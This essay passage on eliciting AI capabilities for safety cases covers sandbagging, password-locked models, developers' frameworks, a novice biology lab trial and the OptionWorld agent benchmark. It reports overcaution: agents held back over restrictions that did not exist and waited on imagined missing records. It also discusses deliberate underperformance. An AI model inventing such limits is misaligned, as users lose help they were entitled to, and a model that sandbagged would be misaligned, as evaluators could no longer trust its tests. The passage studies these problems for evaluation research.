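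Goemans and colleagues treat *under-elicitation*, a failure to bring out the model's full ability, as a separate threat to the argument. It can happen because the evaluators didn't try hard enough or because the model underperformed on purpose (*sandbagging*). Limited effort may be enough if the attacker is unsophisticated, but for a sophisticated attacker, evaluators should improve the prompts, add tools such as a web browser, build software that lets the model work in steps, and fine-tune the model. They should continue until they see no more spurious failures and further work brings little improvement. They should also keep records and transcripts for independent reviewers to check.

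This standard is stricter than the definition of possession used in earlier sections. Success with a French–English dictionary in the prompt doesn't show that a model can translate on its own, but an attacker would still use one. An inability argument therefore has to cover everything the attacker could realistically supply, including documents. For an attacker with good reference material, the difference between an absent fact and an unretrieved one may hardly matter. The difference matters more for estimating how many other people could get the same result.

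Fine-tuning is the main evidence against hidden abilities, and Clymer and colleagues call supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations the gold standard. They also note that it might fail because the model can do the task only by a method that the demonstrations don't use, because there are too few demonstrations, or because the training goes wrong. The experiments with password-locked models showed how much fine-tuning depends on good demonstrations. Goemans and colleagues add that a government might have better training data than the evaluators, such as a private database of software vulnerabilities. Evaluators can't match such data, so the template recommends setting the pass mark low enough that the model wouldn't be dangerous even if it did somewhat better in the real world.

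Clymer and colleagues call the distance between a model's abilities and a dangerous capability a *margin of safety*, and suggest measuring it with easier versions of the dangerous task and with its components. Diagnosing why a model fails helps to estimate this margin. Suppose two models both score zero on a complete simulated attack. One also fails every component, even with the relevant documents in the prompt. The other can do each component but loses track when it has to combine them. The second model has a much smaller margin, because a better harness or a user who keeps track for it might be enough for it to complete the attack.

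Any margin will eventually disappear if models keep improving. Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as practical and potentially strong, but expect them to stop working for systems that can automate half of all cognitive work, since such systems would probably have some dangerous capabilities too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also predicts that early safety cases will rely on inability and that later ones will need other arguments.

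### What developers' frameworks require

Anthropic's rules on elicitation have become less specific. The first version of its policy on catastrophic risks, from September 2023, included figures such as spending 1% of compute on elicitation and leaving a sixfold buffer below a dangerous threshold. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company replaced these in October 2024 with a general requirement to match the effort expected of potential adversaries, and also required informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect the results. It explained that specific methods go out of date and that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine the size of the buffer. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed Anthropic to keep a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away"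 from the thresholds.

The version in force since July 2026 sets no standard for elicitation in its main text. It requires regular Risk Reports with evaluations of relevant capabilities, and says external reviewers should know how such evaluations can mislead. It still allows inability arguments. For example, the case that a misaligned model won't commit sabotage may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations".

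The thresholds in this version of the policy implicitly call for different amounts of elicitation. One threshold for chemical and biological weapons concerns help to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Another concerns help to well-resourced teams that would otherwise need one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A test with simple prompts might be informative about the first group, provided that nobody gives them better prompts, but it would be nearly useless for the second.

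OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company revised in April 2025, treats any one-time elicitation of a frontier model's capabilities as a lower bound, according to the AI Lab Watch blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI planned to combine cheap, frequent tests with less frequent but more rigorous investigations. Sandbagging was one of the areas listed for further research.

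Calling the result a lower bound is correct, but a lower bound can't show that a model falls below a threshold. OpenAI would also need to estimate how much better a different method might do, a problem Anthropic's sixfold buffer was meant to solve. Neither company seems to have found a good replacement for a numerical estimate.

These choices also have legal consequences. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI still based its own decisions on its Preparedness Framework, but by August it was rewriting that framework.

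### When a company cannot rule a capability out

GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, prompted the rewrite. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on recent internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". Critical is the highest level in the Preparedness Framework.

If safeguards depend on a demonstration that the model is dangerous, weak elicitation delays them, because the developer can continue when an evaluator finds nothing. Under a "cannot rule out" standard, the developer needs good evidence that the dangerous capability is absent before it can avoid the safeguards. Weak elicitation doesn't provide that evidence, so the safeguards stay in place and the developer has a reason to elicit well.

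Constantin reported on 18 August 2026 that OpenAI's new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20% (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level (*Path to Astra*). It began a limited release two days later, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI was thus no longer arguing that Astra was incapable of serious harm, and relied on control instead.

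In this case, the company's own assessment confirmed the concern 25 days after the first announcement. One case doesn't show that the standard works well in general, since a rule that declared every model dangerous would also have been right about Astra. Taken literally, the standard is close to such a rule, because nobody can try every prompt. Clymer and colleagues make a similar point about GPT-2, a 2019 model that is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, even though it's hard to rule out that future software built around it could make it dangerous.

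The standard therefore needs a probability below which a developer may treat a capability as ruled out. That depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the model has the capability, M the cost of wrongly declaring it absent, and F the cost of wrongly declaring it present. The developer should act as though the capability is present if

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M)

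If wrongly declaring the capability absent would be 99 times as bad as wrongly declaring it present, the evaluator should declare it absent only when the probability that the model has it is below 1%. In the earlier fine-tuning example, one failure with good demonstrations lowered that probability from 50% to 9%, still far above the limit. A second, independent failure would lower it to just under 1%. With the poor demonstrations from that example, she would need 13 independent failures. But 13 attempts with similar demonstrations would probably fail for the same reason, so repeating them would not bring the probability below the limit.

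For catastrophic harms, M is probably much larger than F, but F isn't negligible. Restrictions can keep a model from people who would use it well, and OpenAI's August announcement says that more capable models can strengthen defence as well as attack. Safeguards also use computing power. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development. Repeated false alarms could also make people stop taking announcements like OpenAI's seriously.

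The two mistakes also differ in how easily they can be corrected. A developer can relax safeguards on a model it wrongly thought dangerous, though it will have lost some time. If it has released the weights of a model it wrongly thought harmless, it can't get them back. This is a good reason to require stronger evidence of absence before releasing weights than before offering a model through a service that the developer can monitor and switch off.

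### A laboratory trial with novices

Evaluations of a model alone leave out the person using it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested people and models together in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial in a physical laboratory. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they worked without guidance on five tasks that modelled a procedure with both legitimate and harmful uses. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

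The main measure was the share of people who completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance, but so few people succeeded that the trial could have missed a large benefit. It had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%.

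Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the group with models, 68.8% completed the cell culture task, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and a larger share reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

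A novice can succeed only if the model has the necessary knowledge and the novice can get the model to produce it, recognise whether the answer is right, and do the work by hand. The completion rate measures all of these together, so it can't show whether the models' knowledge was absent, unretrieved or misapplied, or whether the main obstacle was the novices' laboratory skill.

The transcripts narrow this down a little. In the molecular cloning task, models often gave incorrect sequences and materials. Participants with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the others, but were about equally likely to ask for the right ones. These errors don't show why the models failed. To find out why, an expert could put the same questions to the same models with better wording, and then with the relevant reference material in the prompt, as on the ladder of help.

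Hong and colleagues also suspect that the participants had trouble eliciting what the models knew. Experts often write benchmark questions in technical language, which may give the model a cue that a novice wouldn't provide. Four in ten participants with access to models never uploaded an image for analysis. But people who used the models more were not clearly more successful at cell culture, so asking more often doesn't seem to have been enough. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, which suggests that some of what they needed was easier to learn by watching.

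A third group given complete, correct instructions from an expert would show how much manual skill limited the results. If about 6% of that group finished too, even perfect written advice from a model would have made little difference to novices. If 60% finished, the main limit would be the models' answers or the novices' ability to elicit them, and better models or better prompts could change the result quickly.

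The trial is good evidence that benchmark scores from mid-2025 overstated how much the models helped untrained people in a laboratory. It is much weaker evidence about experts, who can supply cues and spot errors. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. The models are also more than a year old, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026.

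### Capabilities that protect people

An evaluator may wrongly call a model safe if she elicits a dangerous capability too weakly or a protective one too strongly. For example, asking "Is there anything dangerous about this plan?" shows whether a model can recognise the hazard, but not whether it would mention the hazard to a user who had only asked for help with the schedule.

Repetition doesn't help either, because a later success can't undo a missed warning. If a model notices each hazard with a probability of 90%, it has an 88% chance of missing at least one of 20, the same figure as in the earlier calculation. Evaluators should therefore measure how often a model succeeds on every attempt, rather than whether it succeeds at least once.

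A capability that the model has but doesn't retrieve protects the user no more than one it lacks, but the diagnosis helps a developer choose a fix. A developer can supply missing facts through documents or training, and can put a cue for an unretrieved capability into the instructions that accompany every conversation. That cue becomes part of the system, so a test should include it in the same form that users will get. If the model misapplies a capability, a second model that checks its work may help.

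In *OptionWorld*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice and resolve problems that nobody has pointed out to them. They built eight simulated worlds, each covering 60 days of somebody's housing, work or family affairs and containing 24 problems with deadlines. In one problem, an insurer lists a premium as unpaid although the bank has a receipt for it. The agents received events, records and rules about what they were allowed to do, but no list of problems. Six systems went through every world three times. The table gives the percentage of problems that each system recognised in time with supporting evidence, acted on acceptably, and resolved. Resolving a problem includes keeping open an option that the user would otherwise have lost.

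| System | Recognised in time | Acted on | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 77.8 | 68.6 | 61.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.1 | 57.1 | 48.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 54.9 | 40.6 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 54.3 | 40.8 | 35.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.1 | 37.5 | 30.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 50.2 | 28.0 | 23.6 |

Astra and DeepSeek recognised almost the same share of problems, but Astra resolved many more. Grok took no acceptable action on 128 of the 289 problems it had recognised in time. An evaluator who gave credit for recognition would have rated it at 50%, about twice the share of problems it resolved. (Astra ran in a different harness from the other five, so its lead may not be due to the model alone.)

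Agents often failed to reliably solve problems that they reliably recognised. Across the five systems in the shared harness, the agent had the main facts and recognised the problem in time on all three runs for 301 system-problem pairs. It resolved the problem on all three runs in only 143 of these pairs (48%). Feng and colleagues found a similar gap between recalling a user's preferences and acting on them.

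Zhang and colleagues also examined why the agents failed. Across all six systems, about half the failures occurred even though the agent had obtained all the main facts before the deadline. Of the 1,936 failures they classified, 30% came mainly from the agent failing to find, combine or keep information. In 21%, the agent didn't take an available action or adjust one that wasn't working, and in 19% it held back because of a restriction that didn't exist. For another 21%, they couldn't establish a cause from the records.

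These categories only partly match absent, unretrieved and misapplied capabilities. Gemini, for example, tried to send a question about two overlapping appointments on a day when the contact was unavailable. It didn't try again when the contact became available, although the appointments were still in its input and there was time left. This looks like a failure to retrieve an unfinished task. The imaginary restrictions look more like boundary errors. Some agents treated a ban on making commitments as a ban on asking questions. In another case, Qwen's request was rejected, and it guessed that a further record was missing and saved a note to wait for it. It was still waiting five days later, though the rejection hadn't mentioned needing such a record.

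The researchers then tried to repair some failures. In two of three saved situations, adding missing facts raised Gemini's success from none of three attempts to all three. A reminder to follow up or retry worked less well. It produced a new action in one of three attempts in each of two situations, and one of those actions came too late to solve the problem. The results show that these effects are possible, but there were too few attempts to estimate how often they occur.

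In a larger experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave an older model, Qwen3 Max, a note that wrongly forbade it to contact someone. The model made an accepted inquiry in 5 of 60 attempts with the original note, and in 8 of 60 with a reworded note that had the same meaning. With a corrected note, which said that inquiries were allowed but commitments weren't, it did so in all 60. Just as important for safety, the model made no contact in any of 360 control tests in which contact really was forbidden, so the correction hadn't simply made it ignore restrictions.

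OptionWorld compares recognition and action within the same task, so both figures come from agents that had to find the problem themselves, and it doesn't show how much better they would do if asked directly. To measure that for hazards, an evaluator could write the same hazard into two prompts, one that asks whether a plan is safe and one that asks for help carrying it out. She would also need matching plans without the hazard, because otherwise a model that warned about everything would get a perfect score. For the hazards the model identifies when asked, she could count how often it also warns the user or declines the dangerous step when nobody asks.
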